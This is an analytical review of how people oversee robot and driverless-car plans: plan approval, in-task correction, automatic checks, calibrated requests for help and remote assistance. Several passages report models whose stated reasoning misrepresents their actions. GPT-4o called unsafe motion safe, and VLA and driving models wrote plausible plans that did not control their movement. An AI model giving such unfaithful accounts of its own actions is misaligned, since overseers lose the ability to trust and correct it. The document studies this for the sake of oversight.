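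These results are fairly encouraging for people who want to read plans. The versions with a readable plan succeeded about as often as the one without, so designers can choose between them for other reasons, such as speed or the ability to check the plan.

### Training with text and running without it

A developer might still prefer to train a robot on written reasoning but have it act without writing any at run time. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested whether this keeps the benefit. They trained several versions of a VLA on the same demonstrations. One wrote a full reasoning chain before each action, in training and at run time. A "dropout" version was trained sometimes with the chain and sometimes without, and ran without it. A "pre-training" version first learned only to write reasoning, then learned only to act. Another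 was an ordinary VLA trained without any reasoning.

| Version | Writes text at run time | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Pre-training | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Ordinary VLA | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |

The simulated jobs came from LIBERO-90, a widely used set of 90 tabletop tasks for comparing robot policies. Dropping the text did not reduce performance on these tasks. It did on the real robot, but the pre-training version still kept about 70% of the improvement over the ordinary VLA, and it ran about three times as fast as the version that wrote its reasoning out.

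Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks are so alike that the model can memorise the reasoning and doesn't need to write it out. The real tasks were more varied, and without the text, the dropout version more often picked up the wrong object or ran into an obstacle. The difference was largest when the robot was told to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet. It succeeded in six of nine attempts with the text, two with the dropout version and none with the pre-training version. On some other unfamiliar objects, such as a toy watermelon, the two versions without text did slightly better. With about 110 real attempts per version, the eight-point gap between full reasoning and pre-training is uncertain.

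The study also tested whether the reasoning text helps only by giving the model more time to compute. Chen and colleagues replaced the reasoning with up to 300 empty tokens, units of text without content. Success in simulation fell to about 64%, below that of the ordinary VLA. The model seems to benefit from learning the reasoning's content, such as where the objects are, and can use much of it without writing it out.

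If most of the gain survives without the text, developers may not keep it for performance alone, so supporters of plan review depend more on people wanting to read plans. Removing the text did lose some protection against reaching for the wrong object, an error that a reader could spot in the chain, like the hammer labelled as a screwdriver in the study by Zawalski and colleagues. A developer who drops the text may end up with a robot that makes more of these mistakes and no longer shows them in advance.

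### Correcting a surgical robot while it operates

The most detailed example of correction during execution comes from surgery. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) taught a robot to do part of a gallbladder removal. In this step, the surgeon has to close off two tubes with clips and cut them, usually the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies the gallbladder. SRT-H does this with a da Vinci, a common surgical robot that surgeons normally operate by remote control.

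Like π0.7, SRT-H has an upper model that writes instructions and a lower model that moves the arms. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the upper model outputs a task instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a true-or-false flag. The lower model receives the correction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account of the study, the upper model produces these outputs every three seconds from the five latest camera frames, and the lower model generates about two seconds of movement at a time.

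To teach the robot to recover from errors, the researchers recorded people correcting them. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the full set of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. The researchers divided the work into 17 steps: one grasp, six clips, two cuts, and a return to the starting position after each clip or cut. For the grasps, clips and cuts, they also recorded versions that began with an instrument in the wrong place, and the operator showed how to get from there to a good result.

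Recovery is worth so much effort because the risk of failure compounds over a long sequence of steps. If a robot has a 95% chance of completing each of 17 steps and can't recover from a failure, it finishes the whole sequence only 42% of the time. If it recovers from nine failures in ten, its chance of completing each step rises to 99.5% and its chance of finishing rises to 92%. (These percentages are illustrative and are not SRT-H's.) Checking the plan in advance doesn't help with failures of this kind, because the planned steps are correct and the robot fails while carrying them out.

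SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before. ZME Science reports that the system corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one case the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and the upper model redirected it to one. In others the applier overshot the tube or the grasper missed the gallbladder. The upper model chose the right task instruction 97% of the time, but the right correction, out of 18 possible movements, only 70% of the time. A wrong correction probably does little harm if the instrument is still open and another instruction follows three seconds later.

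Eight successes out of eight are limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed on one gallbladder in four would still get through eight in a row about one time in ten. There was also no bleeding and no breathing patient, and SRT-H took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison. Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, told The Robot Report that the new system is like teaching a robot "to navigate any road, in any condition", but it was tested on only eight gallbladders on a laboratory rack.

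The study is weaker evidence for human correction than it may appear. A person can speak to SRT-H while it works and say, for instance, "move the left arm a bit to the left", and The Robot Report adds that the robot learns from such feedback. But in the eight trials nobody did so. Every correction came from the upper model, so the trials don't show how quickly or how accurately a surgeon could steer the robot by voice. (People did help in another way, by loading clips and changing tools.)

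Kim and colleagues compared SRT-H with a version that had no upper model and report that the two-level design recovered better from bad positions, so the result does not favor robots that write nothing. A person can step in with a sentence because the upper model's instructions are in readable text. SRT-H is best seen as support for correcting a robot through text during the job, and it leaves open whether someone should also approve the job beforehand.

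### When a correction comes too late

Supporters of plan approval reply that some damage is done before anyone can speak. A spoken correction helps only if the person can notice the error, say something and have the robot respond before the error becomes permanent. If this takes two seconds in all, the error must be visible at least two seconds before it becomes permanent.

If the table robot carries the bowl towards the edge of the table instead of the box, the person may have four seconds before the gripper opens, which is enough time to say "in the box". If the arm jerks the full cup upwards, the tea spills in well under a second, too quickly for "slow down" to help. If the wet cup slips, neither a spoken correction nor an approved plan helps. Only the robot could react in time, by tightening its grip when its fingertips detect the slip. Supporters of end-to-end control have the better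 answer for that error.

The spilled tea is the strongest example in favor of approval, if the reviewer foresees the spill. Someone who foresees it can also tell an end-to-end robot beforehand that the cup is full, provided the robot has learned how to use that information. Approval adds a chance to think before the robot moves. On the earlier figures, that chance is worth about six seconds per table, so most households could reasonably accept the odd spill, unless the tea is scalding and a child is sitting at the table.

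The reply is much stronger in surgery. The SRT-H paper calls for systems that can recover from "small, non-critical mistakes", and the training data reflect this limit. Hansen and colleagues used clips that didn't lock and scissors that didn't fully close, so that people could practise repeatedly on the same tissue, and made the real clip or cut only in the last repetition. A robot can learn from this how to move badly placed scissors away from a tube, but not how to undo a cut, because nobody can demonstrate that. Scissors can also close in less than the three seconds between instructions from the upper model.

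The recordings also leave out difficult anatomy. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the gallbladders for reasons such as the artery branching or crossing the duct. In the others, people had already dissected the tissue until the duct and artery were clearly visible. A robot trained on these recordings has had no practice with the patients in whom it would be easiest to cut the wrong tube, which is where a surgeon's approval would be most useful.

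But approval doesn't have to cover the whole operation in advance. SRT-H already pauses so that a person can load each new clip or swap the clip applier for the scissors. During the pause before a cut, the surgeon could look at the clips on the tube and approve or reject the cut. The robot could still correct its own aim everywhere else, and each of the two cuts would add a few seconds to the operation.

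## The case for automatic checks, with a person asked only in doubtful cases

A person who has to approve every robot plan must review even the easy ones. Some engineers would have software check the plans first. They think a readable plan is most useful to a program, which can check every plan the same way at any hour, so that a person sees only the few plans the program can't decide on.

Having a person review only doubtful plans can save more time than it takes. On the earlier figures, a one-minute review of every table plan saved only six seconds per table. Suppose instead that software flags one plan in twenty, including four-fifths of those that would spill the tea, and that a person reviews only the flagged plans and again notices half of the faults. Review then saves an average of 4.8 seconds per table and takes 3. The drawback is that one faulty plan in five goes to the robot unreviewed,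 so a lot depends on what the software can detect.

### Rules, simulations and second opinions

The simplest check applies logical rules to the list of steps. Engineers can write these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time that uses terms like "always", "eventually" and "until". For the table, one rule could be that a gripper holding something never opens unless it is above the box. Another could be that a gripper must be empty before it closes on a new object. The software tracks where each gripper is and what it holds through the steps, and stops at the first step that breaks a rule. It would catch a plan that drops the bowl on the floor, and it would not become less reliable after many plans, as a reviewer does when tired.

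Rules miss faults that nobody thought to write a rule for. They also miss faults in the movement between steps, such as the bowl's path through the cup. Kim, White and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboCritics* that checks on code and symbols in general have this second limit, because collisions and excessive speeds appear only in the motion.

A simulation, like the digital twin that JPL used before the Mars drives, can find those by measuring distances and speeds. It still misses errors that appear only during execution, such as a wet cup slipping.

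The third option is to have a second AI model judge the plan. A judge may notice problems that no rule covers, for example that a cup next to a teapot is probably full. But Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, warn that such judges are often overconfident and tend to accept plausible but wrong actions. A judge may also miss the same problems as the planner if both were trained on similar data.

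An engineer can run all three checks on the same plan, and they cover some of each other's gaps. But a fact missing from the scene data is usually missing for all three, and that is the gap that matters most for the tea.

### Five checks on a robot arm's motion

RoboCritics, which a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built, relies mainly on simulation. The user types a request, and GPT-4o writes a program from primitives for a small industrial arm. Software then works out the arm's motion and runs up to five checks on it, each of which returns "OK", a warning or an error:

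- The space check measures the volume that the arm sweeps through. It gives a warning above half of the permitted workspace and an error beyond its boundary.
- The collision check measures the distance between the gripper and the objects, which it treats as simple boxes.
- The speed check measures how fast points on the arm move and gives a warning above a recommended limit, which is one metre per second in the example that the team gives.
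- The gripper check looks for "spearing", in which the gripper moves fast in the direction its fingers point.
- The pinch check looks for narrow gaps between parts of the arm that could trap a hand.

When a check finds a problem, the user sees an explanation and a "Fix" button. Pressing it sends the explanation to GPT-4o, which revises the program for the user to inspect and run again.

Kim and colleagues tested whether putting the rules in the model's prompt could replace the external checks. In one condition, the prompt contained the five rules and told GPT-4o to revise any program that might break them. In the other, GPT-4o instead received the results of external checks on the simulated motion. The model had up to five attempts at each of three tasks, and stopped early if it reported that the program was complete and made no further changes. Each check then contributed up to two points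 to a quality score out of ten.

The team also ran a study with 18 adults, aged 19 to 68, in two groups of nine. Everyone used the same interface to program the same three tasks, with ten minutes for each, but only one group had the checks and the "Fix" buttons. The scores for both experiments were:

| Task | GPT-4o, rules in the prompt | GPT-4o, external checks | People without checks | People with checks |
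|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling (easy) | 5 | 8 | 5.56 | 6.78 |
| Sorting (medium) | 8 | 8 | 5.44 | 6.67 |
| Preparing breakfast (hard) | 6 | 7 | 3.89 | 5.56 |
| Mean | 6.3 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The most useful finding from the first experiment is that GPT-4o, even with the rules in its prompt, often described its programs as safe when the motion included collisions or excessive speeds. In one case it wrote that "Speed was reduced using lib.reduce_speed(25) to enhance safety", but the motion was still unsafe. A person reading that program would have found both the comment and the command sensible, because only measuring the motion could show that the reduction was too small.

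The averages are weaker evidence. They come from three programs per condition, and the two conditions tied on sorting. The model also used all five attempts every time with the external checks, compared with an average of 2.3 when the rules were in the prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. Neither condition reliably removed the pinch points, partly because the available commands gave the model few other ways to move the arm.

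In the study with people, the group with checks scored significantly higher on recycling (p = 0.026) and sorting (p = 0.027). The gap was widest on breakfast, but scores on that task varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = 0.22), and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 4.4. This uncertainty is unfortunate because breakfast was the hardest task, with several subgoals, and the closest to the jobs people would want help with.

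A more serious problem is that the score comes from the same five checks that only one group could see, so that group had the scoring criteria in front of it. None of the checks measures whether the apple ended up in the right box, and an arm that barely moved would score quite well. One participant described a fix that left the robot "stuck trying not to hit the object" when the obvious answer was to go over it. The study does show that the checks led people to write programs with fewer collisions and less excessive speed in simulation, which is useful, but not that the robot completed more of its task. Nobody compared the checks' results with the judgments of robotics experts.

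The participants also chose which checks to switch on, rather than requiring every program to pass them. One wasn't concerned about speed because they assumed the robot would work behind a barrier, another left the checks until the job was working, and a third accepted fixes without reading them. A system meant to spare people the routine cases should probably run the checks on every program by default.

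### Yes-or-no questions about a kitchen

Some faults have nothing to do with motion. A simulation can't determine whether the cereal belongs in the cupboard or the pantry, because that depends on who lives in the house. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) describes STARS, a system that uses software to check whether the robot can do something and asks the user whether they want it done.

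A simulated one-armed robot had to tidy a kitchen with 35 objects, put away 15 groceries and clear 12 objects off an office desk. For each object, GPT-3 proposed several goals, such as a mug from the dish rack ending up in the cupboard with the door closed. The software then checked whether it could parse each goal, whether it could find every mentioned object in the room, and whether the robot could grab the objects it would need to move. If a goal failed, the software sent GPT-3 a short error message, such as "Cannot see a cabinet", and collected new proposals. GPT-4 then picked the most reasonable of the goals that had passed.

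Without help from a user, the robot put 77% to 94% of the objects where the user wanted them, depending on the task. With an earlier method that relied on prompt templates and had no such checks, it placed 35% to 66% correctly. The models tested are now several generations old, so the comparison between the methods is more informative than the percentages.

With user oversight, completion rose to 100%. This was almost guaranteed, because the user could reject each proposal and, if all of them were wrong, dictate the goal. The better measure is how much the user had to say. Users of STARS needed 52% to 68% fewer words than users who supervised the earlier method, and most of what they said was yes or no.

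However, STARS still required the user to confirm each goal before the robot used it. The software made approval much easier but did not limit it to doubtful cases. Approvals became less frequent because the robot could repeat a task it had learned without consulting the language model or the user. A household whose habits don't change would therefore have to answer the questions only once.

### Deciding when to ask

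To ask a person less often the first time round, a robot must tell doubtful cases from clear ones. It can't rely on the language model's confidence alone, because models are sometimes confidently wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence figures into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

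The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to choose a letter, and the software reads the probability it assigns to each.

Those probabilities mean little until somebody has checked them against cases with known answers, which is the purpose of the calibration set. For each scene in this set, a person labels the right option. The software computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that option, so a high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenes, but nine are enough to show the method. Suppose their scores, in order, are:

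0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

If the user wants the right option to be in the set at least 80% of the time, the software adds one to the number of scenes, multiplies by 0.8 to get 8, and takes the eighth score, 0.70. From then on, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

Suppose someone says "put the cup in the box" when there are two cups on the table. The model gives the left cup 0.52, the right cup 0.38, and everything else a combined 0.10. Both cups pass the 0.30 threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. If there is only one cup, the model might give it 0.84 and the bowl 0.11. Only the cup passes, so the robot starts work without asking. If no option passes, the set is empty and the robot also asks.

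A stricter target produces more questions. At 90%, the software takes the ninth score, 0.90, and keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.10. The bowl's 0.11 now passes, so the robot asks whether "cup" might mean the bowl. Nine examples are too few for a 95% target. The calculation gives 9.5, which rounds up to a tenth score that doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option.

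If the new scene comes from the same source as the nine calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an eight-in-ten chance of being no higher than the eighth calibration score, in which case the set includes the right option. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, for example, the planner asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

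For a job with several steps, Ren and colleagues score the sequence by its worst step, the one where the model gave the right option the lowest probability. The guarantee then covers the whole job, although the robot still sees only one step at a time.

### How far the guarantee goes

The 80% is an average over all scenes, including those in which the robot asks. Suppose a robot asks in 60 scenes out of 100 and the person always picks the right option. The guarantee would still hold if the robot got 20 of the other 40 wrong, which is half of the plans that nobody reviewed. This is an extreme case, but people who use the method to decide which plans they can safely leave unreviewed need to know the error rate among those plans, and the guarantee doesn't provide it.

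*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also notes the assumption that the calibration scenes and later scenes are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source. Calibration scenes from a tidy laboratory kitchen wouldn't meet this assumption for a robot working in a family kitchen at breakfast. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the calibration examples in the user's own home. This is a lot to ask of a household, since labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

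Three further assumptions are easier to violate than they seem: the text given to the model describes every relevant object, the arm can carry out whatever step is chosen, and the person answers correctly. In the kitchen test with a real robot, the right plan emerged in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but the robot finished the task in only 76% because the arm failed to carry out some of the correct plans.

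Questions were also more frequent than "only in doubtful cases" suggests. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food to suit a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the model was given. The robot completed the task in 74% of 50 trials, close to the 75% target and up from 38% when it never asked. But it asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials, so it finished at most 8% of its jobs without a person, hardly more than a robot whose every plan needs approval. A simpler method of choosing when to ask needed more help, in 72% of steps and every trial.

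Ren and colleagues made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, and the planner was a 2023 model. A current robot with clearer instructions should ask far fewer questions, though this test can't show how many fewer. The questions were also short, since the person only had to choose from two or three options instead of reading a whole plan.

Later work tries to reduce the number of questions and to avoid assuming that the robot's arm works perfectly. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner so that its probabilities produce smaller sets of candidate actions. It reports smaller sets and fewer requests for help than the methods used for comparison.

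Yuan and colleagues apply the method to policies that don't write a plan. The policy proposes several possible movements, and a world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts what the camera would see after each. A Gemini model describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole", and a judge chooses among the sentences or picks "none of the above". If one movement remains after calibration, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to help with the movement, and the engineers use this help to improve the policy. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods without calibration.

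This design makes the camps less distinct, because it gives an end-to-end policy something a person could read before the robot moves. But the sentences describe predicted images, so they are only as accurate as the world model. The separate response for incapability is probably the more important advance, because asking which hole the user meant doesn't help a robot that can't fit the block into the hole.

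### Driverless cars that ask for advice

Companies already use a version of this arrangement for driverless cars and trucks on public roads. When a vehicle encounters something doubtful, it sends a request and receives advice from a person who may be thousands of kilometres away. The companies call this remote assistance, to distinguish it from remote driving.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Waymo then operated in six US cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) put the number at 15 in August, so the staffing figure may be out of date.

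In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that its human agents do anything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo also wrote that a car may request advice even when it could confidently proceed, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. An answer takes seconds, which is too long to prevent a collision, so the car has to handle emergencies alone.

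If nobody answers a question from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). This is a sensible default for any robot that asks questions, and better than the time-limited veto, which treats silence as consent. However, a safe fallback is harder to carry out for some robots, such as an arm holding a full cup, than for a truck next to a hard shoulder.

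May Mobility's arrangement comes closest to plan review. Its vehicles follow pre-approved driving behaviour on their own, and agents can approve a manoeuvre outside it. The vehicle can still reject, adjust or delay what the agent suggests. Tesla goes further than the others by letting its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

Nobody outside the companies can say how often these vehicles finish trips without a person's help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven operators how often people step in, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, which is fair if the cars resolve most requests alone. But Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions in which a person's input changed the driving plan.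 That figure would avoid the problem Waymo raises, but Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

Asking a person only in doubtful cases can fail even when the software correctly detects the doubtful case, as an incident in Austin, Texas, shows. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo car met an oncoming school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped for children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

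Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, and it extends beyond one agent's mistake. A car that asks whether the signals are active is unsure, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Being able to refuse advice protects against errors the car can detect by itself, such as a suggested path with a cyclist in it, but much less against errors about what it asked.

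The office also wonders whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. That seems an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were out both when the car stopped and when it drove on, and Waymo puts the typical delay from its US centres at about 150 milliseconds.

Ren and colleagues' robot asks which bowl the user meant, which the user knows best. Waymo's car asked a factual question, which a person can get wrong. A robot that asks factual questions needs an estimate of how often its helpers are wrong, but the conformal guarantee assumes that their answers are always correct.

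Waymo's problem with school buses also extends beyond this one answer. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars during the 2025 school year. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened a new investigation covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents that prompted it happened after Waymo said it had completed a software update to prevent them.

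One remedy would be to require more evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes". A "Yes" from the agent could keep the car waiting immediately, while a "No" could release it only if a second agent agreed or the car's own cameras stopped detecting lights and stop arms. Cars would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a parked bus, but one person's wrong "No" would no longer be enough to send a car past children getting on a bus.

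## Does the robot do what its plan says?

Waymo's car acted on the answer it received, although the answer was wrong. Some robots have the opposite problem, in which a person corrects the plan but the robot moves as it would have anyway. Suppose the reviewer of the table plan changes "floor" to "box" in step 3. If the arm works from the camera images and ignores the text, it still puts the bowl on the floor, even though the records show that a person approved the corrected plan.

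The earlier estimate of what review saves, *p* × *d* × *L*, assumed that every correction works. If only a share *f* of corrections changes the movement as intended, the saving falls to *p* × *d* × *f* × *L*. For the rover, an *f* of one in ten would cut the saving from 53 minutes per drive to about five.

This is mainly a problem with learned executors. When ordinary software runs a list of primitives, as in SHRIMP, a step that names the bowl and the box sends the arm to those coordinates unless something breaks. A VLA that receives a sentence has only learned from examples which movements tend to go with such sentences. It can let a reviewer down in three ways:

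- It ignores the plan. The text assigns the bowl to the box, and the arm drops it where it would have dropped it anyway.
- It follows the plan badly. The arm goes for the bowl but knocks it over, or picks up the cup by mistake.
- It writes a plausible story. The text reads "the bowl is empty, so it goes first", and the bowl does go first, but only because it went first in most of the training recordings.

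Anyone watching the robot can see when it executes a plan badly. It is much harder to detect a plausible plan that doesn't control what the robot does, because the text and the movement match until somebody edits the text and the robot carries on as before.

### The second route from camera to action

A reasoning policy receives an observation *o* (the camera images, the joint readings and the instruction), writes a plan *z* and then outputs an action *a*. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, split the probability of a plan and an action into two factors:

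*p*(*z*, *a* | *o*) = *p*(*z* | *o*) × *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this plan, given the observation. The second is the probability that it chooses this action, given the plan and the observation.

The *o* in the second factor lets the policy bypass its plan. Because the part of the model that chooses the action also receives the images, it can learn to rely on them alone. In that case *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*) equals *p*(*a* | *o*), and the action is the same whatever the plan contains. Using *p*(*a* | *z*) instead would let the scene affect the action only through the plan, but the robot would be blind while it moved, so designers have a good reason to keep the *o*.

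Ordinary training doesn't force the model to use the plan either. It rewards the model for reproducing recorded movements, and if people in the recordings always put the bowl in the box, a picture of the bowl and box predicts the movement as well as any text. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show how often robot policies can follow such patterns instead of their instructions. They told four policies to pick up an object other than the usual one for the scene, with both visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies went for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13%. Two of the policies behaved much the same way on real robots.

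A simple classifier could recover the object named in the new instruction from the policies' internal activations, but this information rarely determined what the arm did. A written plan enters a policy in much the same way as an instruction, as text alongside images, so it could easily have just as little effect on the arm's actions.

### Erasing the waypoints

In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the bypass in a hierarchical policy they adapted from π0.5, an earlier model from the company behind π0.7. The planner writes up to seven waypoints, each specifying a target position for the arm, whether the gripper is open or closed, and a duration. The executor turns one waypoint at a time into movement and also has access to the camera images and the instruction.

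The executor starts each movement from random numbers, and Xie and colleagues used the resulting variation as a yardstick for their first measure, sensitivity:

*S* = (median change in the movement when the plan changes) ÷ (median change when only the random numbers change)

Their second measure, utility, is the effect on results:

*U* = success rate with the plan intact − success rate with its targets erased

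To erase a target, they replaced it with the arm's current position, so the plan no longer contained any information about where to go. This changed the movement only 0.6% as much as drawing new random numbers did. The success rate on a set of long simulated tasks stayed at 91%, so *U* was zero. On the same scale, swapping the main camera image changed the movement by 281%, changing the instruction by 158%, and lengthening the duration by four steps by 19%. The executor's timing depended partly on the plan, but its destination came from other inputs. Someone reviewing those targets would have been approving numbers that hardly affected where the arm went, and could not have discovered this from the 91% success rate.

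A robot can evidently depend too much on its plan as well as too little. When Xie and colleagues first tried feeding the target into every layer of the executor, sensitivity rose to 348%, but success fell to 15%. The distance from the arm to the target is roughly the sum of the movements the executor must predict, so during training it could work out most of the answer from the target. The executor learned to rely on that distance, and its response to the images fell to 27% of the earlier level.

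The version that worked adds three restrictions. The new connection is active only in the early, rough stage of generating a movement. Training adds noise to the target, so the executor has to check it against the images, and hides the target completely in 15% of cases. Sensitivity was 42.6%, the executor kept 82% of its response to images, and success rose to 96.2%. Erasing the targets now lowered success by 7.4 percentage points.

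This is a real improvement, but the robot still succeeded in 88.8% of attempts with no targets at all. Erasing a target shows only whether the plan helps. A reviewer would want to know whether the arm goes to a corrected target, which is a more demanding test. The measurements come from simulation, with one training run per version. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 46 to 51 out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

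### Correct text, wrong object

A policy can also write the right plan, use it, and still get the movement wrong. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a reasoning VLA to write the whole plan, the steps already done and the next step. On familiar tasks its text plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, which a reviewer would have been right to approve, but the gripper took the cream cheese.

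Wu and colleagues left the model as it was and added a selection step:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates ten candidate movements for that step.
3. A simulator works out how each one would end.
4. GPT-4o compares the final image with the text and decides whether the movement achieved the step.
5. The robot carries out the first movement that passes.

Going from one candidate to ten improved success by 15% on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. On familiar tasks, the robot succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. The method helped most when the camera angle and background changed. The robot then succeeded only 45% of the time, but this was more than 17% above the next-best method.

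The method works only if at least one candidate carries out the approved step. If the policy does this in one attempt out of five, ten independent attempts include a success about 89% of the time. If it does this in one attempt out of a hundred, they include a success only about 10% of the time. Selection can therefore help a policy that often fails, but it does little for one that almost always goes for the usual object.

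For a reviewer this is nearly as good as a faithful model, because the approved sentence determines which movement runs. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the robot was working in the same simulator that predicted the outcomes, which made the predictions almost perfect. A real robot would need a digital twin or a learned world model, whose predictions would contain more errors. GPT-4o also makes mistakes about fine contact between gripper and object. It sees only the start and end of the movement, so it would accept a path that swings the full cup past someone's face if the cup ended up in the box.

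### How much a correct text can repair

In the correction experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, the robot had a correct instruction throughout. Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA with both correct and incorrect instructions. They used ten simulated tasks in the same tabletop scene, so the camera image doesn't show which task the robot should do. With the correct instruction, the model succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. They then put the wrong object into the instruction, changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". The model wrote its reasoning chain from the altered instruction, and success fell to 11.5%.

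Finally, Trinh and colleagues kept the wrong instruction but inserted the chain that the model writes when the instruction is right. Success rose by 47.8 points to 59.3%, still 38.0 points below normal. Before the test, they had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. All ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points.

The model still received the wrong instruction, which may have conflicted with the chain, so a person who corrects a plan should probably correct the instruction too. Editing the text can also misdirect a robot, so editing access needs the same protection as access to the controls.

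Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied the same model and got a result that seems to contradict this one. They trained a separate program to predict, as the model writes its reasoning, whether that reasoning will be correct, and to steer the model's choice of words if not. This raised the accuracy of statements about what the gripper was holding from 69% to 90%, but the robot's success rate over 1,509 attempts barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. In another test, the robot succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no reasoning.

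Both studies can be right. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was correct, so the model could take the goal from it. In Trinh and colleagues' test, only the chain named the right goal. The model may rely on its chain mostly when no other input specifies what to do. That would be a problem for plan review, because reviewers usually correct a bad plan that followed from a good instruction.

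Karnik and colleagues also compared DeepThinkVLA's stated intentions to grasp or release with what its gripper did during the next ten small movements. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. The 9.0% figure understates faithfulness, since a robot that writes "grasp the bowl" may first have to reach it. But even when the gripper did move, it went the stated way only 37.5% of the time, which is harder to excuse.

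The same editing program did help Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia. In one scene, the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow, but the model planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. With corrected reasoning, the car slowed to a stop. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the share with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

### Text that matches the action without causing it

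Driving models provide the clearest examples of plausible stories. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined ORION, which describes the scene, lists the important objects and states a decision before it produces a path. ORION's driving matched its stated decision to speed up or slow down 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation, so anyone comparing the two would have judged the model faithful to its text.

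Nguyen and colleagues then took text that had accompanied braking and inserted it when the road was empty. It shortened the predicted path at 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it at 81% of steps, by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it at 90% of steps, by 0.85 metres. The text affected ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. A reviewer who changed "keep going" to "stop for the pedestrian" would therefore have had no reason to expect the car to brake.

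Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse with Alpamayo 1.5. Its text often disagreed with its driving close to a hazard, partly because the car had already slowed to a crawl while the text still called for slowing down. But when they inserted a sentence about a car in the way, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less over about six seconds. They treat the size of this effect as an upper limit, because the simulated images were unlike the model's training data, which probably made the model rely more on the text.

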